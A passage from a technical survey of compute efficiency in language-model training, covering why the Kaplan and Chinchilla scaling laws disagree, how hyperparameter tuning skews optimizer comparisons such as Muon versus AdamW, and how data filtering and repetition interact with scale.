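| Tune the batch size and optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.50 to 0.52 |

The reproduction's exponent starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and then lowered it with a correction for batch size, the number of tokens the model processes before each update.

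The output layer turns a model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understates compute by roughly 10 percent for the largest models in the experiments and 90 percent for the smallest. Small models then seem to need less compute than they do, so the estimated best model size is too small at low compute budgets and grows too quickly as the budget increases.

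Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Small models needed fewer tokens than that in total, so they had to train for longer than was efficient to get past the warmup. This again shifted the apparent optimum at low budgets towards smaller models and longer training.

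The batch size caused a similar problem. With about 500,000 tokens per batch, the best small models received only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues used smaller batches for small models and adjusted the learning rate and one of the optimizer's averaging settings to match.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead suspected that Kaplan and colleagues went wrong by not matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that decay lowers the loss considerably but barely changes the best split.

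Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion about counting mainly through calculation. Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary table out of both parameters and compute. Pearce and Song approximate the total number of parameters as

N + 47,491 · N^(1/3)

where N excludes the table. The table accounts for half the total when N is about 10 million, but for very little in a large model. They took the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, simulated 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study, and counted parameters and compute without the table. The fitted exponent was 0.74 with the original constants, close to the published 0.73, although the same formula gives 0.46 when the count includes everything. In a small experiment with models of up to 4.6 million parameters, changing only the method of counting moved the exponent from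 0.49 to 0.74.

Counting was the largest cause in both papers' analyses. Pearce and Song give it more weight, partly because they set out to explain the corrected exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected one. Pearce and Song also did not examine the warmup.

These errors all shrink with scale. In a large model, the output layer takes a negligible share of the compute, 3,000 steps is a reasonable warmup, and the exact settings matter less. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 in the smallest runs but hardly at all in the largest. Errors that affect only one end of a fitted line change its slope, so poor tuning can also create false trends in comparisons between training methods.

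A power law can fit the data closely and still extrapolate poorly. In the reproduction of the older set-up, the power law explained 99.8 to 99.9 percent of the variation in the best model size, slightly more than after all the corrections. But when extended to Chinchilla's compute budget, the original uncorrected fit predicts a best model size of 3.8 trillion parameters, while the corrected fit comes within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size.

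Kaplan and colleagues found that two of their scaling laws conflicted near 9 × 10²³ FLOP, where the law for compute predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed for the small amount of text used. They wrote that their scaling laws must break down at or before that point, though their estimate of it was uncertain by a factor of about ten in either direction. GPT-3's training used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which was already within that range.

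### How much compute the newer rule saved in practice

The multipliers calculated by Gundlach and colleagues depend on how one reads the older rule, from Kaplan and colleagues. For 10²¹ FLOP, the rule gives 7.7 billion parameters in Gundlach and colleagues' version and 4.68 billion in Hoffmann and colleagues'. The figures differ because Kaplan and colleagues stated their rule in terms of the least compute that could reach a given loss, which requires very small batches. Training at the batch size they considered practical takes twice as much compute. Allowing for this factor of two reproduces the figure of 4.68 billion and lowers the multiplier at 10²³ FLOP from 7.3 to 3.9.

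The constants in the loss formula matter about as much. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated them from the same experiments to correct errors in the original fit, and Pearce and Song also use these new values. They give an exponent of 0.51 for model size, which is closer to the results of Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods than the original 0.46 is. The new constants also lower the multiplier at 10²³ FLOP to 3.9. Both changes together lower it to 2.2, and lower the multiplier at 10²⁵ FLOP from 46 to about 8. The gain still grows with compute, but its size is very uncertain.

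The multiplier of 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP is partly an artefact of how Gundlach and colleagues counted parameters. They put a count that excludes the vocabulary table into a formula meant for the total. Converting both parameters and compute with Pearce and Song's approximation lowers the multiplier to about 1.3.

The loss formula may be wrong at large scale. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best models for large compute budgets might be even smaller than their rule implies. *Skaling* (2026) fits a different formula, and its best ratio of tokens to parameters differs from Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio by a factor of 100 at the amount of compute used in frontier runs.

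A more basic objection is that nobody knows how many developers followed the older rule. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their calculation is not causal evidence. Porian and colleagues say the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were trained on about 1.7 and 1.4 tokens per parameter, which it considers close to what Kaplan and colleagues recommended. However, it derives that recommendation from Kaplan and colleagues' formula for loss as a function of model size and data, not from the rule with the 0.73 exponent. For GPT-3's compute budget, Gundlach and colleagues' version of the rule gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, or 0.2 tokens per parameter.

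The loss formula can also be applied to the sizes that developers actually chose. The multipliers below compare each model's compute with what the best split would need for the same loss:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Multiplier, original constants | Multiplier, re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 3.9 | 2.0 |
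| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.2 | 1.0 |

These developers made their models too large for the amount of text, but they wasted much less compute than the rule implies. For GPT-3's budget, Gundlach and colleagues' calculation gives a multiplier of 11. The waste also doesn't rise steadily with compute. PaLM used the most compute of the five, but its developers trained it on more text than GPT-3, Gopher or Megatron-Turing NLG, so its multiplier is lower than Gopher's. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates a gain of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM. The estimate for PaLM is also well below what the 0.73 rule implies.

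The older rule is a poor baseline for other periods. Before 2020, according to Kaplan and colleagues, researchers typically trained models almost until the loss stopped falling, using smaller models and more training than the older rule recommends. By the time training runs reached 10²⁵ FLOP, the newer rule was public, so developers had good reason to avoid the mistake that the multiplier of 46 measures. Many now deliberately train smaller models on more text than is compute-optimal, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

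## Hyperparameter tuning and the dispute over new optimizers

Poorly chosen hyperparameters in small runs helped lead Kaplan and colleagues to the wrong rule for model size, and they can also distort a comparison between two training methods. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the parameters, and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The best values depend on the method, the model size and the length of training. A developer can try hundreds of combinations on a small model but perhaps only one on the largest, so developers often have to guess the settings for the largest models.

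### How tuning creates or hides a trend

Suppose a new method has a multiplier of 1.4 at every scale, and both it and the old method have a scaling exponent of 0.1. A developer finds the best learning rate for each method on a small model and keeps those rates for larger models. One method's best learning rate stays the same as compute grows, but the other's halves with each tenfold increase. Assume a learning rate 2, 4 or 8 times too high raises the reducible loss by 0.5, 2 or 4.5 percent. With an exponent of 0.1, making up for the higher loss takes 5, 22 or 55 percent more compute.

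| Compute relative to the tuned run | Error in the drifting learning rate | Measured multiplier if the new method's best rate drifts | Measured multiplier if the old method's best rate drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 2 times too high | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 4 times too high | 1.15 | 1.71 |
| 1,000 | 8 times too high | 0.90 | 2.17 |

If researchers don't retune learning rates at each training scale, a new method's constant gain can seem to change with scale. The gain seems to shrink and then become a loss if the new method's best learning rate changes with scale, and it seems to grow if the old method's best rate does.

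A badly tuned baseline can also inflate a gain at a single scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) changed only the learning rate in a widely copied training recipe from GPT-3, and a model with 100 million parameters trained up to twice as fast. Several papers that reported twofold speedups for new optimizers had used that recipe as their baseline. Giving both optimizers the same settings is also unfair, because their best settings can differ. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW, the standard optimizer.

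Choi and colleagues showed in 2019 that optimizer rankings change when researchers tune every hyperparameter, including those they usually leave fixed, as Xin (2026) recounts in *Tune the Baseline First*. The ranking therefore depends on the search space, meaning which hyperparameters a researcher varies and over what range.

The comparison between optimizers can also depend on how many settings are tried for each. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 combinations of settings for AdamW and 23 for Muon, a newer optimizer, on each of four small language and image models. They then calculated how much worse the results would be if a developer tried only a few of those combinations. With one random attempt, the loss averaged over training was 7.5 percent above the best result for AdamW and 13.7 percent above it for Muon. With five attempts, the figures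 were 0.4 and 1.7 percent. Other candidate settings would give other figures, but an optimizer that is more sensitive to its settings suffers more when developers make fewer attempts, as they usually do with larger models.

### AdamW and matrix-based optimizers

An optimizer turns gradients, which show how each parameter affects the loss, into updates. AdamW handles every parameter separately. For a parameter w with gradient g, and leaving out minor corrections, each step is:

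m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·m/√v − ηλ·w

Here m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square. Dividing by √v gives all parameters updates of similar size, roughly the learning rate η. The last term is weight decay, with strength λ.

Most of a transformer's parameters are in matrices, and matrix-based optimizers use this structure. Muon keeps a running average M of each weight matrix's gradient. M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists how strongly M acts in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which acts equally strongly in all of them, so that a few strong directions don't dominate the update. It approximates UVᵀ with several rounds of matrix multiplication.

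Shampoo, an older method, tracks the correlations between the gradient's rows and between its columns, and uses them to rescale the gradient. SOAP uses the same correlations to rotate the gradient, applies Adam to the rotated version and rotates the result back. Developers usually apply these methods only to the matrices in the hidden layers and use AdamW for the vocabulary table.

The extra work takes time that most compute multipliers leave out. Wen, Hall and colleagues cite earlier findings that a good implementation keeps this time below 10 percent of each step. But in tests by Akhtar and colleagues, Muon's optimizer step took 56 to 70 percent of the training time, so AdamW did better on language for equal time, although Muon did better for equal data. The tests used an unoptimized version of Muon and only 4,096 tokens per update, and larger batches can reduce the share of time the optimizer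 step takes. Still, even a 10 percent overhead would cancel a multiplier of 1.1.

### Rules for carrying settings to larger models

Developers who cannot tune a large model directly use transfer rules to calculate its settings from those of small ones. The best-known rule is the maximal update parametrization, or muP, which covers changes in width. For AdamW, the argument goes as follows:

1. Each output of a hidden layer is a sum over n inputs, where n is the width.
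2. AdamW changes every weight by about η, whatever the size of the gradient.
3. These changes tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. One update therefore changes each output by an amount proportional to ηn.
4. To keep this change the same in a wider model, η must be proportional to 1/n.

muP holds fixed how much one update changes a layer's output as a model gets wider. If the model becomes eight times as wide, its hidden layers get one eighth of the learning rate. The vocabulary table keeps the same learning rate because the model looks up one row per token instead of summing n inputs. muP also gives the output layer smaller initial values and rescales attention. With Muon, a square hidden matrix keeps the same learning rate at every width because UVᵀ acts with the same strength at any size.

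Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that the derivation of muP unrealistically assumes that width grows without limit while the number of steps and the dataset stay fixed, and that updates line up fully with the inputs. They tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate muP from the standard settings for AdamW. Almost all of muP's benefit came from its change to the vocabulary table's learning rate, which the standard settings make too low in wide models. They also found that under muP, a given error in the transferred learning rate matters less in wider models.

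muP is less reliable outside its assumptions. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that it did not keep the best learning rate constant for SOAP and some versions of Shampoo. Dividing each matrix into blocks of fixed size largely solved this. They also cite a larger study in which muP set learning rates for Adam considerably too high when training text grew with model size. They advise against relying on muP alone when width changes by more than a factor of 10.

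An extension of muP covers models of different depths. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the total change from one update can grow with the number of layers, L. The extension multiplies each layer's output by 1/L and adjusts the learning rates so that every layer continues to learn. Qiu and colleagues used it to transfer learning rates from 3 layers to 192, and every optimizer they tested reached a lower loss with it than without it.

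Neither version covers the length of training. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the best peak learning rate is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of steps, so a run eight times as long needs half the learning rate.

Fitted laws take a different approach. Researchers find the best value of a hyperparameter for several small models and fit a curve. Wen, Hall and colleagues use this form for a hyperparameter h, where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens and the other symbols on the right are fitted constants:

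h = α·N^(−A)·D^(−B) + β

A fitted law needs no theory about what should stay fixed, but it requires many training runs and may fail outside the range they cover. Xin fitted a law for the product of learning rate and weight decay to two model sizes and tested it on a third, about four times as large. The predicted values were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high.

### Weight decay and batch size

Weight decay affects how fast a model learns. Many weight matrices in a transformer work together with a normalization step, so multiplying one of them by a constant barely changes the model's output. Only the matrix's direction, meaning the relative sizes of its entries, matters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain the role of weight decay.

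Let R be the overall size of the matrix and u the size of the optimizer's update before multiplication by η. One step turns the direction by about ηu/R. Updates that behave like random noise add η²u² to R² at each step, while weight decay removes about 2ηλR². The two balance when

R² = ηu²/(2λ)

The direction then turns by √(2ηλ) per step. Weight decay therefore affects the speed of learning as much as the learning rate does, and their product ηλ matters more than either value alone.

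Researchers disagree about how weight decay should scale. For models trained with Muon and muP, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lists three published rules, which make weight decay proportional to 1/D, 1/√(DN), or 1/width. If N and D both increase tenfold at fixed depth, the first two rules divide weight decay by 10 and the third by about 3. The rules agree more closely for small models, where the vocabulary table makes N grow almost in proportion to width, so it is hard to tell from small experiments which rule is right.

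Researchers also disagree about weight decay in AdamW. If the learning rate η falls as 1/width under muP and the weight decay coefficient λ stays the same, the decay per step, ηλ, also falls as 1/width. Qiu and colleagues found this close to optimal for models whose training text grew with their size. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that this standard form makes learning rates transfer poorly in long runs, and that they transfer well when the decay per step does not depend on the learning rate. Qiu and colleagues looked for the weight decay with the lowest loss, while the other paper tested whether the best learning rate stayed the same as models became wider.

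Rules for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size also conflict. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, with variance proportional to 1/B for a batch of B tokens. The learning rate must be proportional to √B to keep the noise in each update constant, but proportional to B to keep the noise constant over a given amount of text, as in a common analysis of plain gradient descent.

Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tested 216 combinations of rules for adjusting Muon's settings to the batch size when training language models. At batches of a million tokens or more, both of the rules they derived from theory did worse than leaving every setting unchanged. The best rule for language models kept the learning rate fixed and raised the weight decay in proportion to the batch size. For image models, raising the learning rate in proportion to the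 square root of the batch size worked better.

### Whether Muon's gain shrinks

Optimizers are a good test of these problems, because two careful studies of nearly the same models reached opposite conclusions. Wen, Hall and colleagues, who first released their study in 2025, compared AdamW with ten rivals. They tuned the settings in three phases:

1. At six combinations of model size and training text, they changed one hyperparameter at a time. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until nothing helped.
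2. At six more combinations, they searched only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale.
3. They fitted a law to the 12 sets of results and used it to set the hyperparameters of models with 1.2 billion parameters.

The gain from matrix-based optimizers fell from a factor of 1.4 at 130 million parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, a slightly modified version of AdamW did about as well as Muon. The fitted scaling laws predict that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter.

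Qiu and colleagues suspected that the settings caused the decline. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model, then scaled the learning rate by muP and the weight decay per step as 1/width. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a multiplier of about 1.4. When they instead held both settings constant across model sizes, the gains quickly disappeared. When they scaled both as 1/width for Muon, a rule that suits AdamW, its multiplier fell below 1.1 for the largest model.

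| | Wen, Hall and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 190 million to 1.4 billion, with the same widths and depths |
| Training tokens per parameter | 20 to 160 | 20 |
| Tokens per batch | At least 400,000 | About 130,000 |
| Settings for the largest models | Law fitted to 12 combinations of N and D | muP, with weight decay per step proportional to 1/width |
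| Check on larger models | Full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters | Learning rate and weight decay doubled and halved for four optimizers |
| Multiplier, smallest to largest model | 1.4 to 1.1 | About 1.4 throughout |

Neither batch size nor the amount of text is likely to explain the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues used smaller batches, which should put Muon at a disadvantage, yet they found the larger gain. Wen, Hall and colleagues used more text per parameter in some runs, but they found that more text increased the gain.

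Weight decay may explain part of the drop in Muon's gain. Wen, Hall and colleagues adjusted Muon's learning rate with scale but kept its weight decay constant. Under the rule Qiu and colleagues used, the decay per step should have fallen threefold between the smallest and largest models. However, most of the drop in the gain, from about 1.3 to 1.1, came between 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, where width grew by only half. On the loss curve Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, that drop corresponds to a loss difference of roughly 0.01 to 0.02. In the full search for AdamW, its fitted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. Muon's settings would have to be several times further from the best loss to account for the drop.

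The AdamW baseline in Qiu and colleagues' study could also have been poorly tuned. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that AdamW's best warmup and batch size changed with scale, while for Muon only the best learning rate did. Qiu and colleagues scaled AdamW's learning rate and weight decay but kept the batch size fixed. If the fixed batch size hurt AdamW more as models grew, it could have hidden a real decline in Muon's gain.

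A full hyperparameter search for both optimizers at 1.2 billion parameters, using the same code and data, would test both explanations. A comparison at about 7 billion parameters would be more informative, because one study predicts a multiplier just below 1 there, while a constant gain would give 1.4. On the loss curve of Hoffmann and colleagues, these two outcomes differ by about 0.025 to 0.03, which is large enough to detect with one well-tuned run per optimizer.

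### Evidence from larger models and newer methods

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports results from Nvidia for models with up to 72 billion total parameters, 8 billion of them active, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently reached lower losses than AdamW. This makes it less likely that Muon falls behind at around 7 billion parameters, but the study gives no compute multiplier. It also used batches of at least 25 million tokens, which favour matrix-based optimizers.

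The Nvidia team did not tune Muon's learning rate separately. They rescaled Muon's updates to the same average size per parameter as AdamW's and used the same learning rate for both. Qiu and colleagues call this method incorrect. For a square matrix of width n, the rescaling multiplies UVᵀ by a number proportional to √n. If the learning rate then falls as 1/n, as muP requires for AdamW, Muon's updates become too small by a factor of √n. At eight times the width, that factor is 2.8. A fully tuned Muon might therefore have done better.

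Wen, Dang and colleagues introduced Hyperball, which removes the need to choose a weight decay for most matrices. It fixes the norm of each matrix and of each update, so the learning rate sets how far an update turns the matrix's direction. Any optimizer can supply the update. Across models with 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 3 for AdamW and 4 for ordinary Muon.

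At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball gave a speedup of 20 to 30 percent over AdamW, and the speedup grew with the length of training. Ordinary Muon gave about 10 percent. The result supports the idea that weight decay caused part of the decline. Wen, Ma and Liang worked on both Hyperball and the study that first found the decline. But Hyperball can help AdamW too. On a public benchmark for small models, Adam with Hyperball needed 4,875 steps, compared with 5,625 for AdamW, and finished with a slightly lower loss. The 20 to 30 percent speedup therefore includes the benefits of both Muon and Hyperball.

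The team also reports runs with 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. Based on the curve of Hoffmann and colleagues, AdamW would need roughly 1.7 times as much text to close that gap. The team chose the settings for both runs by hand, so poor tuning of AdamW could account for some of the gap. Together with the Nvidia results, this is fairly good evidence that matrix-based optimizers still help at this scale, but not that the multiplier is constant.

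A method from Ferbach and colleagues shows how one setting can change the apparent trend. AdamW's running average m usually covers about the last 10 steps, however long the run. Their optimizer, ADANA, lengthens the average as training goes on, by setting

β₁ = 1 − δ/(δ + t)

where t is the step number and δ is usually 8. The average covers about 126 steps at step 1,000 and about 12,500 at step 100,000. A long average also accumulates noise, so ADANA multiplies it by a factor that grows only as t^(1−κ).

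With κ set to 0.85, ADANA's multiplier over a tuned AdamW rose with scale to about 1.4, in models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. With κ set to 0.75, ADANA still beat AdamW, but its gain shrank with scale, so a developer who had tested only that value would have concluded that ADANA loses its advantage as models grow. Muon's gain also shrank in these experiments, but every run used batches of only 65,536 tokens, and Ferbach and colleagues note that larger batches need more study.

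Batch size can change how optimizers rank even when researchers tune each one fully. Dang and colleagues tuned five optimizers separately at each batch size, using 1.7 billion training tokens for every run. SOAP had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens. With batches of 2 million, it came third, and its loss was 0.021 higher than Shampoo's. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which rescaling the gradient speeds up learning but also amplifies noise. Large batches have less noise to amplify, so stronger rescaling becomes worthwhile.

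Batch size matters for scaling because developers tend to use larger batches for larger runs. In the Nvidia experiments, AdamW became less efficient and less stable as batches grew, while Muon and SOAP continued to work well with batches of up to 100 million tokens. An optimizer's compute multiplier could therefore stay constant across model sizes at a fixed batch size, but grow when larger models are trained with larger batches.

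### A tuning gap with a growing remainder

Xin measured how much of the gain reported for one method came from tuning. The method, from *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, weakens Muon's weight decay as the learning rate falls during training. Xin compared it with constant weight decay in small mixture-of-experts models, first using the same settings for both and then the best settings for each. The comparison used bits per byte, a form of loss that does not depend on how the text is split into tokens.

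| Active parameters | Gap with shared settings (bits per byte) | Gap after tuning (bits per byte) | Share that survives tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.035 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.031 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.024 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The shared settings came from a law for a much larger model, and they made the product of learning rate and weight decay too high for both methods. This hurt constant decay more because its best product was lower. At the smallest size, a more thorough search that also varied the learning rate reduced the gap further, to 0.0026. The compute multiplier then fell from 1.52 to 1.03, so about 90 percent of the reported gain disappeared. The new method still did better in all four repetitions with different random seeds, so a small real gain remained.

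The gap grew with model size under tuned settings but shrank under shared ones. Since a constant compute multiplier gives a shrinking gap in loss, a growing gap implies a growing multiplier. But the evidence for growth is weak. Xin trained the two larger sizes with only one seed per setting, and some of the best values lay outside the range of the search. The tuned gap's increase from 0.0036 to 0.0051 is only about twice the typical variation between seeds.

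Shared settings can also hide a gain that grows with scale. When Chen and colleagues trained transformers with their boundary operator using settings tuned for a standard transformer, the loss of an eight-layer model rose by 0.0078 and the improvement in the exponent disappeared. They fitted a separate recipe for each architecture, including the amount of training text, which was 5 tokens per parameter for the standard transformer, 6 with the operator and 7 to 8 with model growth. Retuning the remaining hyperparameters at other sizes changed the multipliers by at most 3 percent, which suggests that the separate recipes were good enough.

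This weakens the case that architecture rarely affects the exponent. Narang et al. and Zhao et al. each used nearly the same settings for every modification. Such tests show which changes work without retuning, but may miss a change that needs its own settings to scale well.

### When fine-tuning reverses the ranking

All these comparisons measure performance at the end of pretraining, the main training run on general text. Developers usually then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 30 million to 600 million parameters using each optimizer, then fine-tuned them on four datasets. They completed nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

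Each model was judged after fine-tuning by how well it had learned the new task and how much its loss on general text had risen. Muon always had the lower loss after pretraining. After fine-tuning, Muon's models were still better if they had seen little pretraining text, but AdamW's overtook them as the amount of text increased. On a dataset of mathematical questions, this happened at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters and at only 10 for models with 600 million.

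A developer who trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter would therefore see Muon ahead after fine-tuning at 30 million parameters and behind at 600 million. Poor tuning is unlikely to be the cause, because Li and colleagues searched widely over settings for both pretraining and fine-tuning. The reversal also appeared when they chose the pretraining settings that gave the best results after fine-tuning.

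They suggest that Muon and AdamW leave models with different safety margins. For each prediction, they measured how far the correct token's score was above the average score of the wrong tokens, divided by the spread of the wrong tokens' scores. A higher ratio means small changes to the scores are less likely to give a wrong token the highest score. Muon's models had the higher ratio after little pretraining text and AdamW's after a lot, which matches the reversal. The experiments stop at 600 million parameters, and the exact crossover depends on the fine-tuning dataset.

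## Data filtering and curation

Choosing better training text can also save compute, though comparisons of architectures and optimizers usually hold the text fixed. Much of the text for language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes a lot of spam and broken fragments. Developers filter it by removing duplicates, applying simple rules about language and repetition, and often using a classifier to select the best pages. DCLM-Baseline, a public dataset, keeps about 1 percent of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens.

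Strict filtering helps small runs most. A small run uses only part of the text that passes the filter, so it doesn't have to repeat any. A large run can use up that text and must then repeat it, and a model learns less from text it has already seen. The compute multiplier of a strict filter therefore tends to shrink with scale and can fall below 1.

### The cost of repeating text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured this cost by training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Some runs made hundreds of passes, or epochs, over the same text. If a dataset has U unique tokens and the model repeats them R times after the first epoch, they estimate that the training is worth this many fresh tokens:

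D′ = U + 15.4·U·(1 − e^(−R/15.4))

D′, the equivalent number of fresh tokens, replaces the number of training tokens in the usual formula for loss. Four epochs on the same text are worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and 16 are worth about 10.6. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16.4. In one test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion.

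This law does not account for differences in text quality, so using it to compare filters requires an assumption about quality. Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens of raw web text. A strict filter keeps 10 percent of them, and each kept token is worth two raw tokens. A moderate filter keeps 30 percent, each worth 1.5 raw tokens. The developer trains a model with 5 billion parameters, just small enough to avoid a second penalty in the law for models that are too large for their unique text.

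| Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Value with strict filter (trillions of raw tokens) | Value with moderate filter | Value with no filter | Multiplier of strict filter over none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 1 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3 trillion | 9 × 10²² | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.98 |
| 10 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 3.3 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 0.35 |

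The strict filter is best up to 1 trillion training tokens, the moderate filter at 3 trillion, and unfiltered data at 10 trillion. By 10 trillion tokens, the strictly filtered text has been repeated for 100 epochs, and further repetition adds almost nothing. The strict filter could do even worse in practice, because the law doesn't account for repetition that harms the model. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some heavily repeated runs.

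The quality values in this example are invented. *InfoLaw* (2026) estimates such values from training runs and combines them with repetition and compute in one scaling law. Its quality estimates were very similar on a second web dataset, but this check covered only three model sizes.

### Experiments with different filters

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed the same reversal in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They compared training on 128 million image-caption pairs from the web with training on only the 10 percent whose captions best matched their images, and measured average accuracy on 18 image tasks.

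When training covered 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filtered data gave accuracy 7.5 points higher than the unfiltered data. Beyond about 450 million, when each filtered pair had been used about 35 times, the unfiltered data did better. Goyal and colleagues also ranked the pairs with a second quality score and fitted a scaling law to separate slices of the data. For ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the law predicts the highest accuracy from keeping the top 10 percent when training on up to 100 million pairs, the top 20 percent for up to 350 million, and the top 30 percent beyond that.

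They concluded that developers cannot choose a filter without knowing how much compute they will use. Their main comparison used one model size and one dataset size, so it isolates the effect of longer training. The crossover might come at a different number of epochs with a larger dataset, because CLIP learns by comparing image-text pairs with one another, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size.

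Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, went further and asked whether language models need filtering at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "and" | 50.4% |
| Limits on repeated lines and phrases | 45.3% |
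| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these rules with similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on each version for increasing numbers of steps, and measured the average loss on three other text datasets. As compute grew, the unfiltered sample went from the worst choice to the best. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss when trained on it than on any filtered version. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with a billion parameters trained on unfiltered text. DCLM-Baseline filtering left only about 14 million tokens, which might have made the test unfair, but raising that to 100 million did not change the result.

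Repetition is only part of the explanation. A model with 15 million parameters kept improving on the unfiltered text up to 100 billion training tokens, but showed no sign of overtaking models trained on text from any of the four looser filters. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle bad text with parts of the network that don't interfere with the rest, while a small model has no room for this. They tested the idea by adding web pages with their words in random order, which harmed the smallest model. Scrambled pages still show which words occur together, and models with 330 million parameters and enough training did better with them than without them, unless the scrambled text was eight times as large as the original sample.

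Larger datasets need more compute before filtering stops helping. To beat RefinedWeb, a model with a billion parameters needed about one epoch on the 670-million-token sample, three on a 2-billion-token sample and ten on a 10-billion-token sample. Larger models needed fewer epochs. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens, and estimated that training on all of it would beat RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate of the pretraining compute used for the largest current models.

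This estimate is very uncertain because the full dataset is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample. They calculated it in two ways, first assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and then assuming four epochs. Both gave roughly 10³⁰ FLOP, but the first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for 42 epochs, and the second implies one with about 170 trillion parameters. The experiments are good evidence that the best filter becomes looser as compute grows, but much weaker evidence about when developers should stop filtering.

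Forethought cites these results as a sign that some improvements lose their value at large scale. However, developers can do more with data than keep or discard a page. For example, they can repeat the best text and use the rest once. Mohri and colleagues did not test such weighted mixtures.

### Making good text last longer

Strict filters remain useful at larger compute budgets when more good data is available or repetition does less harm. Muennighoff and colleagues found that replacing up to half of the training text with code did not lower scores on language tasks. They estimate that doubling a dataset by adding code and then training for four epochs gives eight times as many training tokens, with little loss in value.

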